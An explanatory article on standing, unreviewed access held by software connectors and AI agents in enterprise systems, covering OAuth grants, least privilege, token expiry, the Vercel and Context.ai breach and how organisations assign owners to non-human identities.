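# Unreviewed standing access for software and AI agents in enterprise systems

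## How software gets access to company systems

Unreviewed standing access is permission that a program keeps in a company's computer systems whether or not a task needs it, and that nobody has checked since it was granted. Most of these programs do routine work. For example, a script backs up a database every evening, a payroll package reads the staff list, and a connector (a program that moves data between two other systems) copies orders into a reporting tool. Companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call and what actions to take. All of these programs log in to systems that may hold customer records, money or source code, and the harm that a thief or a malfunction can do through them depends on their permissions.

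This subject is part of identity and access management, the area of computer security that decides who may do what in a system. Four of its terms are easy to confuse.

### Identity, credential, authentication, authorisation

A public library illustrates identity, credentials, authentication and authorisation. Each member's identity is a numbered record, and the plastic card is the credential that proves it at the desk. The librarian authenticates the member by scanning the card and finding the matching record. Authorisation determines what the member may do. The record allows this member to borrow ten books at a time but not to take home the old maps, and the library can change that rule without changing the card. Someone who finds a lost card can also borrow ten books with it, because the scanner doesn't check who is holding the card.

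Saltzer and Schroeder made much the same distinctions in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, to authorise is to grant access to certain information, and to revoke is to take that access away. They called the entity that receives authorisations a "principal" and described it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Under that definition, a principal does not have to be a person. A non-human identity is an account or other identity under which a program, rather than a person, logs in.

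### A new clerk and a nightly connector

Calder Tiles, a fictional wholesaler with two hundred staff, stores its customer details, quotes and orders in Salesforce, a cloud service for sales records. One Monday in March, two new users get access to the system.

The first newcomer is Hannah Wirth, a sales clerk. The personnel office has checked her papers and her manager has requested her account. On her first morning she chooses a password and registers her phone as a second proof of identity. The other newcomer is a connector, a program that an outside supplier sells. Calder's finance department wants each day's sales in its reporting database by breakfast, and the connector copies them there at two o'clock every night. On the afternoon of Hannah's first day, Neil Garside, who administers Salesforce at Calder, spends ten minutes connecting it. The connector runs on the supplier's servers,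 and its job is to read one kind of record in one system and write it to one database.

Hannah and the connector both need an identity, a credential and an authorisation. Hannah can type a password and tap her phone, but the connector runs at two in the morning, when nobody is there to log it in. Somebody therefore has to store its credential where a program can use it unattended.

### The main ways in

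The oldest arrangement is a service account, which an administrator creates for a program to use. Neil could open one in Salesforce under a name such as "reporting-sync", let it read only sales records, and give the supplier its password. Salesforce would treat it much like Hannah's account. Larger identity systems have their own versions. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an application has one global definition, which acts as a template, and a local "service principal" in each customer organisation that uses it. The service principal determines what the application can do there.

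An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with its requests to an API, the interface through which programs, rather than people, use a service. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, a guide to the security non-profit OWASP's list of risks, counts service accounts, API keys and OAuth applications as non-human identities. Strictly, a key is a credential, and the identity is the account it belongs to. The looser usage is common, but it can inflate counts of non-human identities, since one account may have several keys.

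Cloud platforms offer a third route. An administrator assigns a role, which is a set of permissions, to a rented server, and software on that server gets those permissions. Microsoft gives the example of a role on Amazon's cloud that lets a server read, but not change, the files in one storage area. With Microsoft's own equivalent, the managed identity, developers don't handle credentials at all. This removes the risk that somebody copies a password from a configuration file, but it doesn't ensure that the permissions are right or still needed.

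The connector at Calder uses the fourth access method, OAuth. This standard lets a user or administrator authorize one application to act on data in another without sharing a password.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Before such a standard existed, Neil would have given the supplier his own Salesforce password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which defines the current version of the standard, lists the problems with this. The supplier had to store the password, usually in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. To cut off one supplier, Neil had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any supplier exposed everything the password protected. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. Under OAuth, she logs in only with a server that the photo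 site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own credential.

The grant involves four parties. At Calder, Neil acts for the owner of the data, and the connector is the "client". Salesforce is both the authorisation server, which issues credentials, and the resource server, which holds the records.

1. **Registration.** Before it has any customers, the supplier registers its connector with Salesforce. It receives an identifier, which is public, and a secret, which it keeps on its own server.
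2. **Request.** Neil presses "Connect" on the supplier's website. The site sends his browser to Salesforce with the connector's identifier, a return address and a list of scopes. A scope is a named bundle of permissions, and the service that holds the data decides which scopes exist.
3. **Consent.** Salesforce authenticates Neil in the usual way and shows him which application is asking and for what. He presses "Allow". The standard lets the server grant less than the application asked for, provided it tells the application so.
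4. **Code.** Salesforce sends the browser back to the supplier's site with a short code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a life of ten minutes at most.
5. **Exchange.** The supplier's server sends the code and its own secret straight to Salesforce, which checks both and returns an access token and a refresh token.
6. **Use.** At two in the morning the connector presents an access token with each request for records. Salesforce checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the request.

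The design keeps Neil's password from the supplier, and the second step determines what access the supplier gets. Suppose the connector asks for two real Salesforce scopes, "full" and "refresh_token". "Full" gives the application access to all the data that the logged-in user can reach, and "refresh_token" lets it keep working while that user is offline. The extent of "full" access therefore depends on who approves the request. If Hannah had pressed the button, it would have covered the customers and orders that a clerk can see. Because Neil is an administrator, it covers nearly everything Calder keeps in Salesforce. The consent screen is also the only place in the procedure where a person weighs the request, and Hardt leaves it to that person to review the details and decide.

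An access token is a short-lived credential for making requests. In Hardt's sample messages it lasts 3,600 seconds, so the one the supplier received on Monday afternoon would have expired long before the first night's copying. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. When the connector starts at two each night, it sends Salesforce the refresh token and its own secret, without any action by Neil, and gets back a new access token with the same or narrower permissions.

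An application of this kind keeps its tokens on the web server where it runs. Neil, who consented to the access, can't see them and doesn't need a copy. The refresh token would be more useful to a thief than the access token. The IETF, which maintains the standard, warned in its January 2025 security guidance that refresh tokens carry the full access granted to the application. A server-based application must also present its own secret when it renews access, which gives some protection. After a break-in, the supplier can have that secret changed to make the stolen refresh tokens useless, which is much quicker than revoking them customer by customer. The secret gives less protection if it is stored on the same machine as the tokens.

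Whoever runs the authorisation server decides how long a refresh token lasts. Hardt describes refresh tokens as typically long-lasting and sets no maximum. The IETF guidance adds that they should expire after the application has been inactive for some time, but doesn't specify how long. That rule would end access for a connector that no longer runs, but not for one that runs every night, even if the finance department had stopped reading its reports years before. An older release of Salesforce's developer guide gives "valid until revoked" as the default, as does Elements.cloud's *Connecting Elements to Salesforce with a refresh token expiry policy*, a help page for one supplier's own connection. A customer who wants an expiry date has to install the application formally and change the policy. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely*, which covers the company's own command-line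 tool, recommends stricter limits of 90 days or fewer for refresh tokens and 15 minutes for access tokens. By default, that tool's tokens never expire.

### Acting for a user, or as itself

The connector uses delegated permission, so it acts on Neil's behalf and can reach what he can reach. OAuth also lets an application get access without a user. The application authenticates with its own secret, receives an access token and works under permissions that an administrator arranged beforehand. It has little need for a refresh token because it can request another access token the same way. Microsoft calls the two kinds delegated permissions and application permissions. Users may consent to delegated permissions for their own data, unless their organisation's policy forbids it, but an administrator must approve application permissions.

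AI agents get access in the same two ways. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, treats an agent that uses outside services as one more client application. Suppose Calder adds an agent that chases overdue orders. The agent could have its own identity and permissions, which Microsoft recommends for scheduled tasks and monitoring. Or it could act for Hannah when she asks it something, using whatever part of her access she delegates. In that case, according to the paper, a service has to verify that the agent is genuine, and that Hannah has authenticated herself and meant to delegate those permissions. Microsoft also describes a variant for systems that expect a human user, in which the agent's identity is paired with a special user account.

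South expects that in the near term companies will favour the first arrangement, which is in effect a service account with extra details about the agent and its model. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose applying existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. They note that OAuth is the main method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. An employee who links an agent to the company's files will therefore often see the same kind of consent screen that Neil saw. Unlike the connector, the agent will then make requests that nobody wrote down in advance.

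### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, the standard for judging all these permissions, is older than any of the technology. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer published a list of five design principles in 1974, drawn from his work on Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. The next year he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into the tutorial that supplied the definitions of authentication and authorisation above. People usually trace least privilege to this 1975 paper, but the 1974 wording, which Seamons reproduces in his lecture slides, already said that "every program and every privileged user" should work with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job".

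The connector at Calder fails the test by a wide margin, because it needs only to read sales records but has access to everything an administrator can reach. Neil could have come much closer to passing, with the same supplier and consent screen, by creating a separate Salesforce user with permission only to read sales records and pressing "Allow" while logged in as that user. Even the "full" scope would then have covered only sales records. This would have taken perhaps half an hour longer, and the finance department would have received the same morning reports.

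Saltzer's phrase about completing the job applies to how long access lasts as well as how much it covers. If the copying takes ten minutes a night, the connector does not need access for the rest of the day.

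## What makes an authorisation standing

Any grant of access has six parts: an identity, an action, a resource, conditions, a start and an end. In the grant that Neil approved, the identity is the connector, acting for him. The action is anything Neil can do, and the resource is everything he can reach. The conditions are a valid token and, at each renewal, the supplier's secret. The grant starts on a Monday afternoon in March and has no specified end.

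An authorisation is standing if it has no set end, so it stays in force until someone withdraws it, whether or not a task needs it. This doesn't depend on how much access it gives. Even permission to read one short list is standing if no end is set, while broad access that ends when a particular copying job finishes is not.

Access that expires on a fixed date falls between standing access and access that ends with the work. If it expires on 30 June, nobody has to remove it, so it isn't strictly standing. But if the work finishes in April, the access remains for at least two more months, and if the date is distant enough, the access is standing in practice. Watson's IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (2026), proposes that servers tell applications how long an authorisation will last. A server that sets no limit may report a large arbitrary figure, such as ten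 years, which Watson expects to have "a similar practical effect".

### Why access rarely ends with the task

A system can end access when a task finishes only if it has a record of the task, and most grants don't include one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that an OAuth scope such as "files.read" carries no purpose, no limit on the number of uses and no expiry on completion. A token can therefore remain unexpired after the task is complete, a kind of staleness the review calls "authorization decay".

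The practice of granting access by job rather than by task comes from managing people. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for roles because nobody could set up new permissions for a person for every task. Hannah, for example, gets a clerk's permissions when she joins rather than a new set for each quote she writes.

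In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested PORTICO, software that controls which files and commands a coding agent can use and detects when a task ends. In one example, the agent has to change a second file to finish its work, so PORTICO grants access to that file and withdraws it once the tests pass. The agent can't end the grant by saying it has finished, because only trusted events, such as tests PORTICO launched itself, can do that.

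A comparison system gave the same permissions as PORTICO at the same moments but, unlike PORTICO, never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, while the comparison system allowed them all. The design nearly guaranteed that result. The more useful finding is that both systems completed the tasks equally well, so the leftover access contributed nothing to the work in these tests.

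### Standing, privileged, over-broad, dormant

Vendors disagree on whether "standing access" includes dormant accounts, permanently enabled roles or long-lived secrets, according to NHI Management Group, which publishes a glossary of the field. These properties are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together. For example, Neil's connector has a standing authorisation that is also privileged and over-broad, and it renews its access with a long-lived credential. But each property can occur alone, as these invented cases from Calder show.

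| Property | Meaning | A case with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Stays in force until someone withdraws it | A program reads the stock list, and nothing else, every hour with a fresh one-hour key. Neil answers for it, and its permission has no end. |
| Privileged | Allows powerful changes, such as altering other users' access | Neil receives administrator rights for one hour to repair a fault that needs them. |
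| Over-broad | Covers more than the task needs | A program that needs customers' postcodes can read their full addresses until its job ends that evening. |
| Long-lived credential | The proof of identity works for a long time | A server has a five-year certificate, but Neil approves each job separately and the permission ends with the job. |
| Dormant | Valid but unused | A counting tool gets a week's access for a stocktake. The warehouse cancels the stocktake, and the access expires on Friday. |
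| Orphaned | Has no current owner | The employee answerable for a four-day data transfer leaves on the second day. The access ends on the fourth. |

The remedies differ too, so administrators can apply one and neglect the other. Limiting the connector's permissions to sales records would fix the excess breadth, but the access would still be there all day. *What is zero standing privilege?*, by the access-management software vendor Delinea, describes least privilege as limiting how much access an identity has, and zero standing privilege as also limiting when it has that access.

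A check for one combination of properties can miss others. STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces a US government security rule for Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The auditor checks the list of active role assignments and records a failure if any privileged role has an end time of "Permanent". The end time is the right field to check, but the rule covers only privileged roles, so the stock-list program in the table would pass.

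### Rotating a credential is not ending an authorisation

Replacing a program's key, which administrators call rotation, stops the old key from working but does not change what the program is allowed to do. It is easy to mistake for a limit on access. When a library replaces a lost card, nobody can borrow with the old one, but the member can still borrow ten books.

An authorisation that never expires is standing, even if the credentials issued under it last only an hour. On Amazon's cloud, ordinary access keys are what AWS calls long-term credentials, which don't expire. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* describes the alternative, credentials that last from a few minutes to several hours. A program can request new ones before the old ones run out, as long as it still has permission to do so. A program that gets a new key every hour for a role that never expires uses 8,760 credentials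 in a year, all under the same authorisation.

Hourly rotation limits how long a thief can use a key copied from a log file. It helps much less if the thief has taken over the server itself. AWS makes a rented server's temporary credentials available to every application running on it, so a malicious program there can collect each new key as easily as a legitimate program can.

According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke temporary credentials before they expire, but the system checks their permissions at every request. If an administrator removes those permissions, the program's credentials remain valid but no longer give it access to anything.

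*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing the identities of AI systems, lists short-lived credentials and task-limited access as two separate controls. But it places zero standing privilege under credentials, describing it as a design in which agents never store them. An agent could meet that description by fetching a new credential for every run while keeping a role that nobody ever withdraws.

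Watson's draft distinguishes a refresh token from the authorisation it is used under. By the draft's definition, a refresh token does not "grant authorization or renew authorization"; it is only used to obtain new access tokens within an existing authorisation. The draft therefore has two time limits, one on how long an application may hold a refresh token without exchanging it and one on the authorisation itself.

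Suppose a server requires an application to exchange its token at least every seven days, and a user approves access for ten. If the application exchanges its token on day 2, the new token has seven days left and the authorisation has eight. If it exchanges again on day 7, both have three days left, because the token may not outlast the authorisation. Regular exchanges renew the token but do not extend the authorisation, so access stops on day 10. If the application instead waits until day 8 to make its first exchange, the server refuses the token, although the authorisation has two days left.

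Neil's connector, under the default settings, has no second clock.

### Harder cases

**Some tokens keep working after the user logs off.** A connector can therefore run overnight, after the user has gone home. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, allows this by design. Its "offline_access" scope is for applications that must work while the user is away. *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) specifies that a server should revoke refresh tokens issued without this scope when the session ends, and normally should not revoke those issued with it. Auth0, which sells login services, cites this rule in its support article *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout* to explain why tokens in its own product still work after a log-off.

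The connector's access is standing because Neil approved it with no end date, not because its token still works after he logs off. Logging off ends Neil's session, and the connector's task was never part of that session. If he had approved access for ten days, the token would keep working through many log-offs but still stop on the tenth day.

**A temporary grant can become standing if it renews itself.** Some renewal is unavoidable because, as South notes, long tasks can outlast an access token. Whether the grant becomes standing depends on what can make renewal fail. Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing credentials, offers tokens with and without a maximum lifetime. An ordinary token might last 30 minutes at a time, and a program can renew it repeatedly for up to 24 hours, after which renewal fails. A "periodic" token has no maximum, so it can last indefinitely if the program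 renews it in time.

A periodic token that a timer renews is therefore standing, because access continues until someone stops the timer. It is still safer than a permanent grant in one respect, since the token expires at the end of its current period if Calder switches off the program and forgets about it. If the timer renewed the token only while the task was open, access would end with the work and so would not be standing.

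A user can hold a permanent right to request temporary access. Microsoft calls such role assignments "eligible" because the user must activate them before use, while "active" assignments need no further step. Once activated, an eligible role gives the same access as a permanently active one. The US rule described above prescribes changing assignments from active to eligible as its fix.

The role is temporary, but the right to activate it, called eligibility, may be standing. How much that matters depends on what activation requires. A thief with Neil's password would still have to get past a colleague if one must approve each request, but would have the role within seconds if the system approves requests automatically. Programs are especially exposed to this because they can't tap a phone to confirm who they are. Monofor, another seller of access-management software, recommends reviewing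 eligibility every three or six months so that it doesn't "become the new standing privilege". Microsoft also lets administrators set start and end dates for eligibility.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar split for agents that run on a schedule. The owner grants a long-lived "standing delegation" that cannot act on any system and can only authorise a short-lived delegation for each cycle of work. Under this scheme, the connector would always be entitled to request permission at two each morning, but would hold a usable permission only while copying. The entitlement is still standing, and its safety depends on the software that decides whether a cycle is due.

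Every January a program spends three hours collecting figures for Calder's annual accounts. Nothing needs the access from February to December, so it is hard to treat the job as a single task that never ends. If the permission stays in place between runs, it is standing, and it is also dormant for most of the year.

An idle-time limit works badly for a job that runs once a year. The refresh token expires after perhaps 90 days without use, and the January run fails until someone approves the connection again. Someone then has to look at the permission every year, but the finance department also has a reason to ask for an exemption. Watson suspects that fear of interrupting a service has discouraged time limits on authorisations generally, and proposes that applications warn users before access runs out. For a job with a known date, it is simpler to grant access on the morning of the run and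 end it that night.

### Hours held and hours used

The definition determines only whether an authorisation is standing. The degree to which it is standing can be measured by dividing the hours in which a program used its access by the hours in which it held that access.

The connector works for ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. It holds access for all 8,760 hours, so it uses 0.7% of them. The annual-accounts program uses three of its 8,760 hours, or 0.03%. If Calder instead gave the connector a one-hour grant each night, it would hold access for 365 hours a year and use 17% of them. A program that watches for fraud around the clock, with an authorisation that never ends, would use 100% of its hours and still have standing access.

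Idle hours matter because a thief chooses when to use a stolen credential. CrowdStrike, a security company, notes that an intruder can use a privileged account's powers whether the account is busy or idle. The connector runs for ten minutes a day, which is 1/144 of the day. Someone who steals its credentials at a random moment and tries them immediately will always succeed if the access is standing, but would succeed only about once in 144 times if the access existed only during the run.

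That comparison overstates the benefit of the shorter window, because a thief can wait until two in the morning. The shorter window still helps, because the wait gives Calder up to a day to notice the theft and change the credentials, and the thief then has ten minutes to copy data rather than all night. It doesn't help if the stolen credentials are enough to request a new grant at any hour.

The fraction ignores what the access reaches, so a connector that reads customers' bank details for ten minutes a night scores the same as one that reads the public tile catalogue for as long. It also ignores how easily someone could steal the credential. A program whose key has been pasted into a shared document and one whose credential never leaves a well-protected server can both score 0.7%. Calder could also raise the connector's score to 100% without protecting anything, by making it copy all day.

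The real connector works only at two, so a request in its name at noon is a strong sign of theft, provided somebody compares the logs with the schedule. Timing gives no such sign for a program that runs all day. If Calder restricted the connector to its ten minutes, a thief's requests would have to arrive among the genuine ones, and Calder would have to detect them by checking what was requested rather than when.

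## Why new hires are reviewed and software often is not

Hannah Wirth and the connector got access to the same Salesforce system on the same Monday in March. Several people had to act before Hannah could log in, while Neil Garside gave the connector access by himself in ten minutes that afternoon. The difference in oversight grows over the following years because the personnel office tracks Hannah's job, while nobody at Calder tracks the connector's.

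### A clerk's access from hiring to departure

Hannah's access starts from her personnel record. The personnel office checks her identity papers and enters her name, department, job title and manager in its database. Her manager then requests the accounts she will need. Neil gives her the role of sales clerk, which comes with a clerk's permissions, instead of choosing her permissions one by one.

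Larger companies automate much of this. *Securing the Future of IAM* (Li, 2026) describes how software at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sets each employee's permissions based on the team and job function recorded in the personnel system. When someone changes teams, the software removes old permissions as well as adding new ones. When someone leaves, it withdraws their access to all connected systems within minutes. The article advertises jobs at Coinbase, so it probably shows the system at its best, but the design is common.

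If Hannah moves to purchasing after two years, the change in her record prompts Neil to remove her access to the customer files and give her access to the supplier files. If she resigns, everyone knows her last working day in advance. The connector goes through few changes like these.

| Stage for Hannah | Counterpart for the connector |
|---|---|
| Personnel record | None. Salesforce has a technical entry for the application, but Calder has no record of what it is for or who wanted it. |
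| Identity check | Partial. Salesforce checks the connector's identifier and secret, which shows that a request comes from the registered application. Nobody looks into the supplier. |
| Manager's request | None. The finance department asked Neil for morning figures and never discussed access. |
| Role | None. The connector can reach whatever Neil can reach. |
| Transfer | None. If finance starts using the figures for something else, the permission stays the same. |
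| Departure | None. The connector has no last working day. |

### The argument in four premises

The usual explanation for this difference has four premises:

1. An employee's access starts from a personnel record, while a program's access starts when a developer, an administrator or a user clicks a button.
2. No later event, such as a transfer or a resignation, prompts anyone to look at the program's access again.
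3. Often nobody owns the program's identity, meaning that nobody is answerable for it and its permissions.
4. Cutting off a program may break a working process, while leaving its access in place costs nothing that anyone can see.

A company can fix one of these and still have the problem. For example, assigning an owner may not help if that owner never has a reason to review the access.

### Other checks on software

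Companies check software, sometimes more strictly than they check staff. Programmers review each other's code, purchasing departments assess suppliers, and IT departments approve changes before anyone makes them. But these checks mostly don't cover what the software is permitted to access.

In a code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change and looks for bugs, security holes and poor style. tianpan.co's *Shadow agents the AI legal found during incident review* (2026) points out that reviewers don't learn to notice when a three-line addition lets a language model read regulated customer data. At Calder, any code reviewer would have missed the problem. The supplier runs the same code for every customer, whether a clerk or an administrator pressed "Allow", so the excess access does not appear in the code. The General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021),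 a guide for US government agencies, lists code review and a check for least privilege as separate steps.

A supplier assessment examines a company, including its security practices and contract terms. It can show that the connector's maker secures its servers, but not that Neil should have set up the connector from an account with fewer permissions. It also describes the supplier only as it was on one date. Lema AI's *What vendor risk teams can learn from the Vercel breach*, a blog post from a company that sells supplier monitoring, notes that a tool can gain more access after passing its assessment.

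Change approval is the existing process closest to the missing review of software's access. An approver typically asks whether a change could interrupt a service and how to undo it, and could easily also ask which permissions it needs and when they should end. But pressing "Connect" on a website doesn't alter a server or install anything, so many people wouldn't think of it as a change that needs approval.

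The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Software goes through many checks, but they can all miss a permission, and a breach in 2026 began with one they missed.

### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Context.ai sells AI agents to businesses, and in June 2025 it also released AI Office Suite, which let individuals use agents to create presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (19 April 2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings for Google Workspace, Google's package of company email and documents, appear to have let the employee grant such broad access.

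In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment it used for the product. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the environment and the product. In April, with information from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

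According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include API keys and database passwords. The attacker obtained variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable back later.

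The breach also exposed the credentials of other programs. Vercel told the affected customers to replace them and warned that deleting a project or account was not enough, because stolen credentials might still give access to the customer's other systems. It described these customers as "a limited subset" and later found a few more accounts. A check with GitHub, Microsoft and others found no tampering with the code packages that Vercel publishes. Vercel also warned that the break-in at Context.ai might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. It closed the incident on 16 October.

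Vercel and Context.ai each put some of the blame on the other, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. They agree that the attacker went from Context.ai to the employee's Google account and then into Vercel. Neither company explains how a token issued to one application led to control of the employee's whole account.

It is less certain how the intruder got into Context.ai. CyberScoop's headline comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*. Hudson Rock sells data about computers infected with password-stealing malware. According to its records, a program called Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included Google Workspace credentials and keys for several developer tools. Its database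 contained no other infected computer at Context.ai, so Hudson Rock judged it "highly probable" that the attacker got in through this one.

The date fits, and the stolen credentials would have been useful. But an intruder could have used a method that leaves no trace in Hudson Rock's database, and Context.ai's statement doesn't mention malware. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying later that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that intelligence pointed to malware spread in search of "valuable tokens". That makes an infected computer more plausible but doesn't show that it was this one.

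Some later accounts omitted the word "probable". The security company Trend Micro first dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024, but later revised its analysis and stated as fact that the intrusion began with the Lumma infection in about February 2026.

The thief's identity is also in dispute. On 19 April someone using the name ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered what they described as Vercel's source code, databases and internal access for $2 million. Hudson Rock named the group as the intruder. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved* reported that the group denied involvement. An analyst at Google called the seller a likely imposter. The seller also posted a sample with details of 580 Vercel employee accounts, but Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft* noted that nobody had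 verified it.

A supplier assessment would probably not have prevented the breach, because Vercel had bought nothing from Context.ai. Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* that the attackers exploited "a definition gap" rather than a gap in procurement. A tool could hold wide access to Vercel's data without counting as a vendor.

SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) accepts that the "Allow All" grant was too broad, but argues that the whole chain of steps matters more than any one of them. SpecterOps sells software that maps the routes an attacker could take through a company's accounts. Its argument is reasonable, because the same stolen token would have done much less harm if the employee's account had not led to customers' variables, or if Vercel had treated every variable as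 sensitive by default. But somebody could have removed the grant in a minute, whereas changing how Vercel stored its customers' settings was a larger job.

The breach is good evidence for the first premise, because one employee gave an outside program access with a click and Vercel's settings did not stop it. It is weaker evidence for the second, because neither company has disclosed when the employee granted the permission or whether anyone at Vercel looked at it afterwards.

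### Leaving dates and idle accounts

An employee's access is supposed to be reviewed when the employee changes jobs or leaves, but the review often comes late. Auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) examined the accounts of people who had left Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and found that 84% of them (159 accounts) had stayed active after the person's last working day. HSToday's *OIG Finds Weaknesses in ICE’s IT and Network Access Controls* reports that supervisors and system administrators had not followed the procedure for closing them. DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023) gives a figure of 75% for the disaster agency FEMA. Both percentages count any account left open past the last working day, whether for one day or a year.

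A more recent audit covered Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from October 2024 to December 2025. It found that the agency had not promptly disabled 20% of the sampled accounts of people who had left, and that 17% of employees who had changed posts still had access they no longer needed (Jamison, 2026, *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control*).

So the second premise can rest on the fact that employees have a leaving date, but not on companies and agencies reviewing their staff well. The auditors could work out that 84% of the accounts were late only because they knew when each person had left. Nobody could calculate such a figure for Calder's connector, because there is no date by which its access should have ended.

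FEMA also disabled accounts that had become inactive, and HSToday reports that this caught 214 of the 263 accounts that FEMA had failed to close promptly. This safeguard works much better for people than for programs because people who leave usually stop logging in. The connector logs in every night, so neither this rule nor an idle limit on its refresh token would ever cut off its access.

Some events should prompt a review of a program's access, such as a contract ending, a department switching to a different tool, or a supplier closing a product. But the people who hear about these events tend not to be the ones who administer permissions. When Context.ai closed AI Office Suite, the permissions that users had given it no longer served any purpose. The closure did not by itself withdraw them, because the service that grants a permission, in this case Google, keeps the record of it. The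 closure also could not recall the tokens that the intruder had already copied.

One important exception to the premise is that Calder's connector acts on Neil's behalf, so it should stop working if he resigns and Calder disables his account. Somebody would then have to decide whether finance still needs the figures. This would be a rough review, and under pressure a colleague might simply reconnect the program with another administrator's account or keep Neil's account open after he leaves.

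This exception creates a trade-off. Neil should have created a separate Salesforce user limited to sales records. But that user would have stayed active after he resigned, and the connector would have kept running with nobody left who remembered why. The narrower permission is still much the better choice, but it makes naming an owner more important.

### Access without an owner

The connector has three possible owners. Neil approved it, but he doesn't read the reports. The finance department reads the reports but has never seen the permissions. The supplier runs the program but can't decide what Calder should share. Each could reasonably assume that one of the others is looking after it.

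Li traces part of the problem to the way companies set up service accounts, which belong to a piece of running software rather than a team of people. In Li's experience, companies govern their employees' access carefully but leave service accounts with broad, permanent permissions that nobody audits. The harm lasts because a reviewer usually can't tell from a list of permissions whether a program still needs them. Judging that requires knowing what the program does, and when an account has no owner, even a conscientious reviewer has nobody to ask.

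The CBP audit found that everyone on the agency's network, more than 76,000 people, had access to one highly privileged service account, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Any of them could have changed passwords, permissions and security settings. The agency also had difficulty identifying which of its accounts were privileged. It blamed human error and an inability to track changes in access over time, and has since revoked the excess permissions that the auditors identified. The case is consistent with the premise but doesn't prove it, because an account can have a recorded owner and still be open to everyone.

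Some organisations do register their software. GSA's *Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Policy* covers people, devices and technology under one definition of identity. Coinbase requires every AI agent to have a human owner and an owning team, and flags the agent if its owner leaves the company. *Identity security for AI agents* (Anthony, 2026) reports a wider move towards named human owners for agents. That report comes from a conference held by a seller of identity software, whose customers are probably more interested in the subject than most companies are.

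GSA's playbook is the most detailed of these schemes. It treats certain programs, which it calls digital workers, much like new employees. Each has a sponsor, who is a government employee responsible for its compliance, and a custodian, who manages it day to day. The sponsor checks that it has only the access it needs. Both confirm their responsibility every year, or every six months for the riskiest programs.

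The playbook bases how much of this a program needs on its total points across six factors. It is meant for programs that use AI or make their own decisions, which the connector hardly does, but the scoring shows how much Neil's choice of account mattered.

| Factor | Connected through Neil's administrator account | Connected through a user limited to sales records |
|---|---|---|
| Runs unattended | 10 | 10 |
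| Data it can reach | 55 (personal information) | 5 (ordinary business data) |
| Reaches internal and external networks | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of its output (internal reports) | 5 | 5 |
| Type of account | 35 (administrator) | 10 (standard) |
| Acts on its own conclusions | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **115** | **40** |

The second column assumes that the sales records contain no personal details. A score of 91 or more is "critical", the highest level, and 40 is "moderate". The same program doing the same nightly job would therefore be rated two levels lower if Neil had logged in as a different user.

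The scheme is optional, and agencies may decide that a program with 35 points or fewer needs no digital identity. That program then gets no sponsor and no check for least privilege. The playbook asks agencies to reassess such a program whenever its code changes, but its access can grow even if the code stays the same, for example when somebody adds confidential files to a folder it already reads.

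Agencies also can't simply put programs through the process for people. GSA's *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?* reports that agencies try this approach most often, and that it may hinder them in setting up a program's identity or access, for example when they assign it a group account with excessive privileges. The forms don't fit either, because they have a field for where the worker sits, which is meaningless for a program, and no space for the name of a custodian.

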